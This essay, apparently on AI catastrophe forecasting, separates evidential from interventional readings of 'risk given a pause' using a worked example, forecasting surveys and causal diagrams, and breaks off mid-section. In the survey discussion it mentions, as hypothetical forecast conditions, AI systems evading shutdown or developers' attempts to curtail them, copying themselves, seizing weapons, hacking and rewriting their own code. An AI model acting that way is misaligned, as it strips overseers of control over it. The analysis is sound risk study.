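# "Risk given a pause": evidential and interventional readings of conditional AI catastrophe probabilities

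## Two meanings of "risk given a pause"

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably bad and irreversible loss. AI researchers shared such estimates among themselves for years. The estimates reached a much larger public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that drew more than 110 million views on X, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Deciding what to do about the danger requires a more specific estimate than P(doom). One candidate is the risk of catastrophe given a pause, which is a halt or cap on the development of more capable AI.

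"Risk given a pause" can mean the risk in a world where a pause happens. It can also mean the risk if someone imposes a pause, regardless of what would normally lead to one. If pauses happened at random, these would be the same number. But governments and companies are most likely to pause when something has frightened them, and whatever frightened them is also a reason to think catastrophe more likely. So even if a pause would lower the risk in every situation where anyone might try it, worlds with pauses could still be more dangerous than worlds without them.

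### What people assume when they state a P(doom)

Many of the best-known estimates come from interviews. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on stage in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and the podcaster and AI researcher Lex Fridman at about 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who did much of the early work on neural networks, gave 10% to 20% on CNN in August 2026. He added that anybody who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess", according to Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). A month later Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the odds of extinction within a decade at over 10%. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research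 Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, put them above 50%, as quoted in Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*.

These people are not all estimating the same thing. Some mean literal extinction by "doom", Scribner notes, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Hubinger and Soares gave a deadline; Amodei's remark had none. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sets such figures against the standard of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. Tetlock wants a forecaster to pin the prediction to something objective, set a date, and wait. (Harford concedes that waiting is not a wholly satisfactory tactic when the prediction is everyone's death.)

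Besides meeting Tetlock's two requirements, a risk estimate meant to guide policy should state what it assumes people will be doing about the danger in the meantime. Hardly anyone states this. For example, Soares says that catastrophe is not inevitable and wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI systems, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement*. His estimate of more than 50% therefore cannot be the risk he sees under such a halt. Presumably it assumes that governments mostly do not listen, but readers have to infer this.

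Some statements do spell out the assumption. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, wrote that he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers build it "without more robust alignment", so his claim covers only one way of building it. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an MIT survey of 272 experts, asked for probabilities under "business as usual" and again under "pragmatic mitigations", though its threshold for catastrophe (more than a million deaths, for example) was far below extinction.

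When the assumption is hidden, a number that seems to be about technology can include a forecast about politics. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, made this unusually visible in June 2025. In the remark that opens the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, he reasoned that if P(doom) is high, all of humanity will at some point line up to prevent it, so the risk has a "self-modulating aspect". This made him optimistic. But his optimism is justified only if people do respond, so a listener who took it as a reason not to respond would undermine it. By the same argument, if humanity rallies mainly when the danger is great, seeing it rally is evidence that the danger is great.

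Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, dislikes the practice of swapping P(doom) figures, partly because "you want action-conditional doom", meaning the risk given that people do some particular thing. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces his complaint and recommends keeping at least two numbers apart: the risk if someone builds superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, and the risk all things considered. One commenter objected that developers will not be using present techniques by then, so the first number could badly overstate the danger.

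Yudkowsky is right to ask for a figure attached to an action, but it is unclear from his phrase which figure is needed, because "conditional on a pause" has two meanings.

### Learning that a pause happened, and imposing one

In probability theory the bar in P(A | B) stands for "given". The definition is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

which applies whenever B has some chance of being true. In words: keep only the cases where B holds, and ask in what share of them A holds too. If it rains on 10 of the 40 days when the sky is grey at dawn, then the probability of rain given a grey dawn is a quarter. Nothing in the definition concerns causes. P(A | B) is what a well-informed person should believe about A after learning B and nothing else.

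A conditional probability is sometimes the wrong number to use, as a barometer shows. A low reading is good evidence of a storm, so P(storm | low reading) is high. Now suppose someone opens the case and pushes the needle down. The reading is low, but the chance of a storm is unchanged, because the push caused the reading and the air pressure did not.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, devised a notation for the finger. He writes P(storm | do(low reading)) for the probability of a storm when somebody sets the reading from outside. The operator do(B) makes B true by fiat and cuts B off from its usual causes, while everything else, including whatever B itself brings about, goes on working as before. (Pearl also worked out a calculus for deriving such quantities from ordinary data, which the example below is simple enough to do without.)

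The evidential reading of "risk given a pause", P(catastrophe | pause), is the probability of catastrophe on learning that a pause has occurred. The interventional reading, P(catastrophe | do(pause)), is the probability of catastrophe if someone imposes a pause regardless of what would otherwise have led to one. The barometer is an easy case because its needle has no effect on the weather. A pause may well affect the risk, and it is also evidence about the risk, so the evidential probability reflects both.

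### The alarm example

A small model is enough to distinguish the two meanings. Its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates.

The model has an alarm, a pause and a catastrophe. An alarm is public evidence that AI systems are more dangerous than people had thought, such as a serious incident or a failed safety test. It occurs with probability 0.3. After an alarm, a pause follows with probability 0.6. Without one, a pause happens anyway with probability 0.1. The chance of catastrophe depends on both:

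- After an alarm, it is 0.30 with a pause and 0.50 without.
- Where there is no alarm, it is 0.03 with a pause and 0.05 without.

So a pause cuts the risk by two fifths whether or not there has been an alarm. "Pause" means one fixed measure throughout, although real pauses vary widely in who stops what and for how long, as did the partial pauses that AI companies announced in 2026.

It helps to picture 10,000 possible worlds that follow these probabilities exactly.

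| | Worlds | Catastrophes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, pause | 1,800 | 540 | 30% |
| Alarm, no pause | 1,200 | 600 | 50% |
| No alarm, pause | 700 | 21 | 3% |
| No alarm, no pause | 6,300 | 315 | 5% |
| All worlds | 10,000 | 1,476 | 14.8% |

On the evidential reading, the risk given a pause is the share of worlds with a pause that end in catastrophe. There are 1,800 + 700 = 2,500 worlds with a pause, and 540 + 21 = 561 of them end in catastrophe, or 22.4%. Of the 7,500 worlds without a pause, 915 end in catastrophe, or 12.2%. Someone who learns that a pause has happened should therefore raise their estimate of the risk from 14.8% to 22.4%, and someone who learns that no pause has happened should lower it to 12.2%.

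On the interventional reading, we keep all 10,000 worlds and impose a pause on each, including those that would not otherwise have paused. The intervention does not change how many worlds have alarms, so 3,000 still have an alarm and a 30% risk under a pause, while 7,000 have no alarm and a 3% risk. That makes 900 + 210 = 1,110 catastrophes, or 11.1%. Forbidding a pause everywhere gives 1,500 + 350 = 1,850 catastrophes, or 18.5%.

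| | Pause | No pause |
|---|---|---|
| Observed (evidential reading) | 22.4% | 12.2% |
| Imposed (interventional reading) | 11.1% | 18.5% |

Catastrophe is nearly twice as likely in worlds where a pause happens as in worlds where none does, but imposing a pause makes it less likely.

Written as weighted averages, the two figures for a pause show where the reversal comes from:

P(catastrophe | pause) = 0.72 × 0.30 + 0.28 × 0.03 = 0.224

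P(catastrophe | do(pause)) = 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.03 = 0.111

Both lines use the same two risks, 0.30 after an alarm and 0.03 without one, but weight them differently. Alarms make a pause more likely, so 1,800 of the 2,500 worlds with a pause (72%) had an alarm, compared with 30% of all worlds and 16% of worlds without a pause. Worlds with an alarm are also ten times as dangerous as the others under either policy. Comparing the observed figures therefore attributes to the pause the whole difference in risk between a group where most worlds had an alarm and a group where most did not. Statisticians call a common cause of the policy and the outcome, such as the alarm here, a confounder.

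Within either group the two readings agree. If there has been an alarm, the risk with a pause is 30%, whether the pause came about by itself or somebody imposed it. A commenter on the LessWrong post wanted forecasters to use roughly this sort of number, the chance of a bad outcome given both the underlying facts about AI systems and the strategy for dealing with them. Fixing the facts removes the ambiguity if they include everything that influences both the decision to pause and the risk. The example is built so that the alarm is the only such factor, but nobody has a complete list for the real world.

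The example also assumes that an imposed pause works as well as one that arises by itself. This may not be true, because a government that suddenly ordered a halt, with no alarm to rally support, might find it hard to enforce.

The overall figure of 14.8% corresponds to an ordinary P(doom). If an interviewer asked a forecaster with exactly these beliefs for her P(doom), she would say 14.8%, which already accounts for a one-in-four chance of a pause. A colleague who took the question to be about continuing without a pause would say 18.5%. The colleague would sound more worried, even though their beliefs are the same. The gap between their answers would be larger if they thought a pause was more likely or more effective.

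### What the distinction does not settle

The alarm example assumes that a pause lowers risk, from 0.50 to 0.30 and from 0.05 to 0.03. Other inputs would give other answers, so the example doesn't show that pauses are a good idea in general, or that the evidential reading generally hides their benefit.

A pause might have no effect, leaving the risk at 0.50 after an alarm and 0.05 without an alarm. Or it might increase the risk. JD Vance, the US vice president, raised a version of this worry in an interview quoted by Axios, when he wondered whether China would also stop if the United States paused. If a pause in one country lets less careful developers elsewhere take the lead, the risk with a pause might be 0.55 after an alarm and 0.06 without an alarm. The table compares these two variants with the original example, with everything else unchanged.

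| Effect of a pause | Observed pause | Observed no pause | Imposed pause | Imposed no pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps (the alarm example) | 22.4% | 12.2% | 11.1% | 18.5% |
| Does nothing | 37.4% | 12.2% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Harms | 41.3% | 12.2% | 20.7% | 18.5% |

In all three rows the observed risk is higher with a pause than without, so someone who knew only this could not tell whether the pause lowered the risk, raised it or made no difference. The imposed figures distinguish the three cases, but only because the model specifies what a pause does, and people dispute what a real pause would do.

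The error can also make pauses look better than they are. Alarm is one reason for a pause, and competence could be another. Governments that manage to agree on a halt and enforce it probably handle other parts of the problem well, and their worlds might be safer for that reason even if the halt itself did little. A forecaster who thinks of a pause mainly as a sign of competence will give a low figure for the risk given a pause, and the figure will be low partly because of that competence.

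## Telling which meaning a published figure has

Forecasters rarely say whether they mean a conditional figure evidentially or interventionally, and many have probably never had to choose. A reader can often tell from the wording, from what would make the condition come true, and from how the researchers obtained the number. If those clues don't settle it, the reader can ask the forecaster, or judge for her, whether she would change the number on learning that a lottery had imposed the policy.

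### The lottery question

One way to test a forecaster's figure for the risk given a pause is to tell her that the government chose by random draw whether to pause, and that the draw ordered a pause. If she holds the beliefs in the alarm example and first answered 22.4%, she should lower her answer to 11.1%, because a random draw is not evidence that there has been an alarm. If she first answered 11.1%, she has no reason to change it.

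So if her figure changes, it was evidential. If it stays the same, it can serve as an interventional figure, whatever she meant by it. She may have assumed all along that the pause was imposed, or she may believe that pauses and danger have no common cause, in which case the two readings give the same number.

The lottery has to impose the same pause that she had in mind. If she pictured a treaty with inspectors and the lottery imposes a six-month halt in one country, her number may change just because the two pauses differ.

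### Clues in the wording, the criteria and the method

Wording is the weakest clue, because the usual phrases ("given", "conditional on", "if there is a pause") fit both readings. Some phrases do favor one reading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* concerns a randomized trial of how much language models improve people's laboratory skills. Forecasters predicted that if someone repeated the trial and found a fivefold improvement, this would be "associated with" a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That figure can only be evidential, because a trial result does not cause outbreaks. A phrase like "a pause would halve the risk" describes the effect of a pause, so it is interventional.

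The resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether an event counts as having happened, are usually more informative. They can show whether the condition itself includes a warning sign. Developers might halt training for many reasons, but "developers halt training after a serious incident" can only come true if a serious incident has happened.

How a figure was elicited also matters, including any reasons the forecasters gave. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies forecasting methods, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. One question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do such things as copy itself and avoid shutdown. A "no" would make the more worried participants less worried, because they would take years of progress without those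 abilities appearing as evidence of lower risk. A law that forbade METR to run its tests would also make a "no" more likely, but that "no" would not be a reason to worry less.

There is also an arithmetical check for forecasters who publish enough numbers. Evidential figures have to average out to the overall risk:

P(catastrophe) = P(pause) × P(catastrophe | pause) + P(no pause) × P(catastrophe | no pause)

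In the alarm example, the observed figures give 0.25 × 22.4% + 0.75 × 12.2% = 14.8%, which is the overall risk. With the same weights, the imposed figures give 0.25 × 11.1% + 0.75 × 18.5%, or about 16.7%, which is too high. If a forecaster's figures fail this check, either she did not mean them evidentially or she made a mistake. Passing does not show that she meant them evidentially, since interventional figures also pass when there is no confounder.

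### The conditional trees study

FRI's study of "conditional trees", which ran from May 2022 to October 2023, is a useful case because the researchers documented their method fully. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the nearer-term events that would most change people's views on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They defined this as the world's population falling below 5,000, with AI as a proximate cause.

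They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record on short-range forecasts. Interviewees named events that would shift their estimates, and question writers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. After a quick filtering round, thirteen questions went into a main survey. Eight superforecasters answered them, while eleven experts, mostly people already worried about AI, each got a random few, so only four to six experts answered each question. For each event, respondents gave the probability that it would happen and the probability of extinction if it did.

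The experts' average forecast for extinction by 2100 was 16.8%, and the superforecasters' was 0.25%. McCaslin and colleagues then divided each person's forecast given the event by the same person's overall forecast, and called the average of these ratios the relative risk. In medicine, relative risk usually compares people who have an exposure with people who lack it, but here the baseline is the forecaster's overall estimate. In the alarm example, an observed pause has a relative risk of 1.5 by this measure, and an imposed pause 0.75.

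| Event | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking warning shot, by 2050 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Administrative disempowerment, by 2030 | 1.9 | 13.4 |
| No aligned general AI, by 2070 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | not asked | 23.2 |

The method leaves little doubt that these figures are evidential. McCaslin and colleagues ranked their questions by "value of information", meaning how far a forecaster expects to change her mind on learning the answer. The survey software asked respondents to revise whenever the chance of the event, multiplied by the risk given the event, exceeded their overall risk. Of the two kinds of figure, only interventional ones can break that rule. In a follow-up, seven of the superforecasters assigned probabilities to sixteen combinations of four events, and the researchers showed each of them the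 overall risk that the answers implied. The researchers note that the links between events may be causal but need not be, and that the interviewers did not ask about causality.

The power-seeking question shows why the ratios should not be read as effects. It resolves positively if AI developers try to disable or destroy one of their own systems, which must have cost at least $5 million, after it has shown behaviour such as seizing weapons, hacking, or evading its developers' attempts to curtail it. Conditioning on this event multiplies the estimated risk by 1.4 for the experts and 2.4 for the superforecasters. If these ratios measured the effect of the shutdown, they would imply that developers should leave the system running, but shutting it down is presumably a good idea.

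The condition combines an alarm with a response to it, and the alarm is why the condition indicates higher risk. A lottery could order a developer to destroy an expensive system, but it could not make the system seize weapons beforehand. The same pattern appears in the worlds with both an alarm and a pause. Their risk is 30%, about twice the overall 14.8%, even though the pause has lowered it from 50%.

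The question about aligned general AI (a system with broad human-level abilities that reliably does what people intend) has the same feature in reverse. The superforecasters thought extinction slightly less likely if no such system exists by 2070. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that respondents may have inferred that a world without aligned general AI probably has no general AI at all. That inference is reasonable, but it would give no reason to expect a lower risk if aligned general AI were missing because somebody had sabotaged alignment research.

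### Outliers, warning shots and cancelled effects

The 13.4 in the table, for administrative disempowerment, is mostly due to one superforecaster. Administrative disempowerment means that AI systems lock large numbers of people out of some part of ordinary life, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for a year or by keeping 5% of adult citizens from voting. This superforecaster thought it very unlikely (0.5%) but would raise the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, a ratio of 100. The other seven superforecasters' ratios averaged about 1. Three of them would not change their estimate of extinction risk, and one would lower it. Nobody in the group gave a ratio near 13.4. The experts' 1.9 depends less on one person, although it comes from five people, one of whom gave a ratio of 3.

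Will Aldred, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised a different objection. He was surprised that the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely with a warning shot as without one. He wrote that a warning shot probably does mean that AI is more dangerous, but that it could also prompt leaders and the public to act, and so might lower the risk overall. He found it far from obvious which influence was larger.

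Aldred's two influences are the two parts of an evidential figure. Forecasters learn something about the world from the event, and the event also changes the world. A careful respondent accounts for both. A respondent can therefore give a ratio of 1.9 and still believe that warning shots galvanize people, as long as they think the bad news raises the probability of catastrophe more than the useful reaction lowers it.

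The researchers replied that the samples were small and that this particular kind of warning shot might not provoke much of a response. In their earlier project, the worried participants, many of whom resembled or overlapped with these experts, would have lowered their estimates after escalating warning shots that kill many people or do great damage. So roughly the same group of people would raise their estimates after one kind of warning shot and lower them after another. It would be wrong to quote any of these ratios as "the effect of a warning shot on risk", because the ratios are not effects and the kinds of warning shot differ so much.

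Resolution criteria can also exclude one of the two influences. The superforecasters' largest ratio, 23.2, is for the question about a million deaths, which resolves positively only if an expert panel finds, within two years, that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar incident by less than 10%. The condition can therefore be true only if the galvanizing effect fails. (This ratio also depends heavily on one person's strong opinion.) The expert who proposed the disempowerment question had also made an inadequate response part of the condition, but the final wording left that out.

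The study's closest question to a pause, taken from the forecasting platform Metaculus, was about compute restrictions, meaning limits on the computing power that developers may use. Superforecasters rated it almost useless as an indicator, at 0.13% of the greatest possible value of information. They may have thought the restrictions unimportant, but an effective policy can also get a low score. If a pause in the alarm example cut the risk by about two thirds instead of two fifths, the observed risk would be about 12.2% in worlds with a pause and in worlds without one. Learning that a pause had happened would then not change a forecaster's estimate of the risk, even though the pause prevented catastrophe in many worlds.

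FRI later posted the extinction question and four of the indicators for the public on Metaculus. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) includes "conditional pairs", which ask for the chance of extinction if an indicator event happens and the chance if it does not. Forecasters score best by giving evidential figures, because the platform scores only the branch that comes true and the event happens from its ordinary causes.

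### The AI Pathways workshop

A year before the conditional trees report, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, held a two-day workshop called AI Pathways. Aldred wrote it up. About twenty forecasters and specialists took part. Each question got five or six answers on average, and the published numbers are medians. Most questions were about either the probability of a policy if some development occurs or the probability of some development if a policy is in place.

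One figure of the first kind concerned limits on computing power in the United States. Participants put the chance of such restrictions by 2025 at 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" occurred beforehand and at 10% otherwise. They counted a disaster as moderate if it led a head of state or senior minister of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public, so the phrase means something close to an alarm and far short of human extinction. Several participants reasoned that a warning shot would win support for policies that were politically out of reach. They had an effect in mind, so the figures are probably close to interventional. The figures are also a direct estimate of how much an alarm raises the chance of restrictions, which is the tendency that makes observed pauses misleading. These forecasters expected restrictions to be three times as likely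 after an alarm, whereas a pause is six times as likely in the alarm example.

A figure of the second kind concerned recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable and use the new abilities to improve further. The workshop took place soon after the release of Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, programs that wrapped a language model in code so that it could pursue a task step by step, and participants considered whether such systems might rewrite that code. They put the chance at 90% without restrictions on the API, the interface through which software calls a model, and 67% with restrictions that would stop models from calling themselves. They gave those restrictions a 7% chance of being in force by 2027.

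In the next sentence, Aldred concludes that for anyone worried about self-improving models, raising the chance of such a policy is "potentially a high impact intervention". He draws the same conclusion from a second pair of forecasts, 60% if both API restrictions and export controls on models are in place and 90% if only one or neither is. Moving from conditional forecasts to a claim about impact is sound only if participants would also have said 67% for restrictions imposed by lottery.

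The 23-point gap may reflect what participants thought the restrictions would do, since the restrictions act directly on the mechanism in question and it would have been natural to consider their effect. But the workshop's forecasts show that participants expected policy to follow alarming events. If they pictured API restrictions arriving after a frightening incident, the 67% includes that bad news, and imposed restrictions would do better than the gap suggests. If they took the restrictions as a sign of a competent government, the gap could instead overstate their effect. Since the account does not explain how participants imagined the policy coming about, Aldred's "potentially" is fair, and the size of the gap deserves little weight.

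### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies often use scenarios in their questions. These studies are harder to classify because a scenario describes a state of the world but may not include how it came about.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 FRI study, is a mixed case. The median estimate from its 46 experts for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Part of the increase is causal, since a model with that skill could help an attacker. But such a model would also be evidence that AI in general is advancing quickly, and forecasters may have included whatever else they expect in that case. The study's questions about safeguards lean further towards the interventional reading, because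 "efficacy" in the title refers to effects, and the natural way to answer is to hold the models' abilities fixed and estimate what the safeguards change.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. If AI progress by 2030 is slow, so that AI is merely a capable assistant, the median expert puts the probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. If progress is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical work, the median is 10%.

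The institute describes this as the result of "moving from the slow world to the rapid world", which suggests that someone could obtain the lower risk by changing the pace of progress in our world. The wording for the cybercrime forecasts in the same survey is more neutral, with losses about 52% higher in a world with rapid progress than in a slow one. This difference in phrasing cannot mark a difference in meaning, because forecasters answered both questions under the same two scenarios.

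The scenarios describe only how far AI has come by 2030. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's earlier question about them was what share of the panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030. Panellists could agree that progress had been slow without agreeing on a reason. If progress was slow because the technology turned out to be difficult, AI would probably be less dangerous for decades. If it was slow because governments held back a technology that could have moved fast, the danger might return when they stopped. If most forecasters had the first kind of slow world in mind, 2% is too low for a world in which somebody imposes slowness. But many gave a causal reason for the fivefold gap, that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, so the gap is best treated as evidential, with a causal part of unknown size.

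In the same survey, experts and superforecasters gave an unconditional 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The US government's suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026 did not count because the models had already been released. Forecasters who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold a Mythos model as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They expect the capabilities that worry them to prompt governments to act. If the panel estimated the risk of catastrophe given such a restriction, its answers would probably be evidential unless forecasters were asked to ignore what had prompted the restriction.

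Some surveys avoid the problem by stipulating the policy, with varying success. The MIT survey, for example, compared business as usual with "pragmatic mitigations". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that under business as usual, experts gave at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm within five years (losses of more than $100 billion would be enough) in 18 of 24 areas of risk. With mitigations, the probability stayed above 10% in five of them, including weapons and cyberattacks. The respondents were comparing two courses of action in the same world, and nothing in the second scenario suggests that an alarm had prompted the mitigations. These figures are probably as close to interventional as a general survey gets.

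A single added word is a less reliable sign of which meaning a figure has. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey at a Harvard event, reused a question about human extinction or permanent disempowerment from an earlier survey of AI researchers, adding the word "unimpeded" in brackets. The audience's mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. The paper lists the added word as only one of several possible explanations for the difference, along with the self-selected audience and the two years between the surveys.

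"Unimpeded" is also ambiguous in the same way as "given a pause". Someone who takes it as information about what happened may infer that nothing very alarming occurred, since otherwise somebody would have intervened. In the alarm example, that person answers 12.2%. Someone who takes it as an instruction to rule out intervention, whatever happens, answers 18.5%.

The economist Jason Abaluck has made the fullest recent attempt to specify a conditional forecast. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes that AI models with access to AI developers' code and research notes should keep forecasting the chance of disaster if current plans continue. A high forecast would trigger a pause, and developers could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen. He requires each forecast to specify the condition, the outcome and its severity,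 the deadline, the geographical scope, and the part the AI model must play in causing the harm. In his example, OpenAI deploys a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards, and within a year of that date an incident to which the model contributed substantially kills at least a million people.

Even when all five components are fixed, the figure could have either meaning, because none of them covers why OpenAI went ahead with deployment. Suppose it left out the safeguards because its tests had found little danger. Then deployment is evidence that the danger is low, and the risk given deployment is lower than the risk if OpenAI had to deploy regardless of what the tests found. In this case the evidential figure understates the interventional risk, and for a tripwire an underestimate is worse than an overestimate.

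Abaluck writes that forecasts of "counterfactuals", meaning how the risk would change under different regulations (the interventional reading), are in principle more relevant to decisions than conditional forecasts. He uses conditional forecasts anyway because the effect of a regulation depends heavily on its details. He argues that conditional forecasts can show that some action is needed without showing which.

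## Calculating the effect of a pause with causal diagrams

A forecaster needs interventional probabilities to show which action would help. If she has only evidential ones, she can sometimes convert them, but the conversion depends on her view of what causes what, which she can write down as a causal diagram.

Economists face the same problem with taxes. Governments change tax rates in response to economic indicators and political pressure, so data on past tax changes also reflect those causes. A government choosing a new rate wants to know the effect of the rate itself. Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models*, criticise a popular method that estimates a policy's effect from the average outcome when the policy was in force. The method works only if past decisions did not respond to anything else in the system, and they note that this condition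 excludes most policies of interest. It would certainly rule out using the method to estimate the effect of a pause.

### Drawing the diagram

A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects directly. The arrows may not form a loop, so nothing can be its own cause.

Up to now the alarm in the alarm example has stood in for the danger itself. But a failed safety test doesn't kill anyone. The test fails because the systems are dangerous, and a catastrophe may follow for the same reason. So the diagram needs a fourth variable, danger, meaning that the AI systems under development really could cause a catastrophe:

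```
danger → alarm → pause → catastrophe
danger → catastrophe
```

Most of a causal diagram's assumptions are in its missing arrows, because an arrow allows for a direct effect while a missing arrow rules one out. This diagram has no arrow from alarm to catastrophe, so an alarm can change the risk only by prompting a pause. It also has no arrow from danger to pause, so nobody pauses because of something the public doesn't know.

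The following assumptions about danger reproduce the earlier table exactly. Of the 10,000 worlds, 3,700 are dangerous. These are all 3,000 worlds with an alarm (there are no false alarms) and a tenth of the 7,000 without one. The risk of catastrophe in a dangerous world is 50% without a pause and 30% with one, and in a harmless world it is zero.

A forecaster cannot infer the direction of the arrows from the table alone. Suppose that pauses happen at random and that a pause causes the alarm, because the public takes it as an admission that something is wrong. Suppose also that the resulting panic makes a catastrophe more likely. The counts of alarms, pauses and catastrophes could all stay the same. But the worlds with a pause would be a fair sample of all worlds, so imposing a pause would raise the risk from 12.2% to 22.4%, the rates observed in the table, and the same data would be evidence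 against pausing.

*The Effects of Interventions*, a textbook chapter by Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), illustrates this with a drug example. If sex influences who takes the drug, the analyst should calculate the benefit for men and women separately and then average. If the third variable is instead blood pressure at the end of the study, which the drug changes, she should use the combined figures.

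### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Adjusting for a variable means comparing only worlds where it has the same value, then averaging the results. Whether this helps depends on the variable's position in the diagram.

Danger is the confounder in the full diagram because it makes both a pause (through the alarm) and a catastrophe more likely. A forecaster should adjust for a confounder or for a variable that carries its influence, as the alarm does here.

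A mediator is a variable through which the pause affects risk. Suppose a pause works by giving researchers time to finish safeguards, which are ready in 60% of worlds with a pause and 20% of worlds without one. In a dangerous world, the risk is 10% if the safeguards are ready and 60% if they are not. These figures average out to the 30% risk with a pause and 50% without one given above. Among dangerous worlds where the safeguards are ready, the risk is 10% with or without a pause, and where they are not ready, it is 60% either way. Someone who adjusted for safeguards would therefore conclude that pausing is useless, although it reduces risk by making the safeguards more likely to be ready.

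A collider is a common effect of two other variables. Suppose world leaders hold an emergency summit whenever there has been a pause, and also whenever their intelligence services learn that AI systems are dangerous, which the services always do if it is true. To rule out confounding, suppose also that a lottery decides whether there is a pause, so that the risk is 11.1% with a pause and 18.5% without. Among worlds with a summit, the risk with a pause is still 11.1%, because every world with a pause has a summit. The risk without a pause is 50%, because a summit happens without a pause only if AI systems are dangerous. The pause therefore seems to cut the risk by almost four fifths, when it really cuts it by two fifths.

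So a forecaster estimating the whole effect of a pause should not adjust for a mediator, or for a collider that the pause helps to cause. A survey can make its respondents adjust for such a variable by adding a condition dated after the pause. For example, "the risk given a pause, assuming adequate safeguards by 2035" holds safeguards fixed, even though a pause is partly meant to make them adequate.

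### d-separation

In larger diagrams it is harder to see by eye what to adjust for, and there is a mechanical test. A path is any route along the arrows, whichever way they point. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give the conditions under which a set of variables blocks a path:

- The path contains a chain (X → M → Y) or a fork (X ← M → Y), and the middle variable M is in the set.
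- The path contains a collider (X → M ← Y), and neither M nor anything that M affects is in the set.

If a set of variables blocks every path between two other variables, it d-separates them (the "d" stands for "directional"). The two are then independent once the values of the variables in the set are known.

Two paths connect pause and catastrophe in the alarm example. One is the arrow from pause to catastrophe, which is the effect we want to measure. The other is

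pause ← alarm ← danger → catastrophe.

Paths like this one, which start with an arrow into the pause, are called back-door paths. They create an association without carrying any effect of the pause. The alarm is the middle variable in a chain on this path, so adjusting for it blocks the path.

In the counts, about 75% of worlds with a pause are dangerous, compared with 24% of worlds without one. But whether or not there is a pause, all worlds with an alarm are dangerous and 10% of worlds without an alarm are. Once we know whether there was an alarm, a pause is no further evidence of danger.

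Under the back-door criterion, adjusting for a set of variables is enough if the set blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that the policy affects. The set need not include the confounder, which helps here because nobody can measure danger directly. In an example from Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, a study did not record patients' socioeconomic status, which influences both their weight and whether they take a drug. The researchers can adjust for weight instead, as long as status affects recovery only through weight.

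The alarm can also be a collider. Suppose some countries are more open than others. Incidents there tend to become public, and their governments are also readier to halt AI development, for reasons unrelated to danger. That adds another back-door path:

pause ← openness → alarm ← danger → catastrophe.

The alarm is a collider on this path, so the path is blocked until the forecaster adjusts for the alarm, which she has to do to block the original path. Among worlds without an alarm, a pause suggests an open country, where the absence of an alarm is better evidence that AI is safe. This makes the pause look more protective than it is. She can fix this by adjusting for openness as well. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell discuss a similar diagram in which every adequate adjustment set contains the collider, so "never adjust for a collider" is too simple a rule.

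### Deleting arrows

In a diagram, do(pause) means deleting every arrow into the pause and leaving all the others in place:

```
danger → alarm
danger → catastrophe
pause → catastrophe
```

The back-door path has gone, and any remaining association between pause and catastrophe is the effect of the pause.

Deleting arrows has a counterpart in algebra. A diagram allows a forecaster to write the probability of any complete combination of values as a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes:

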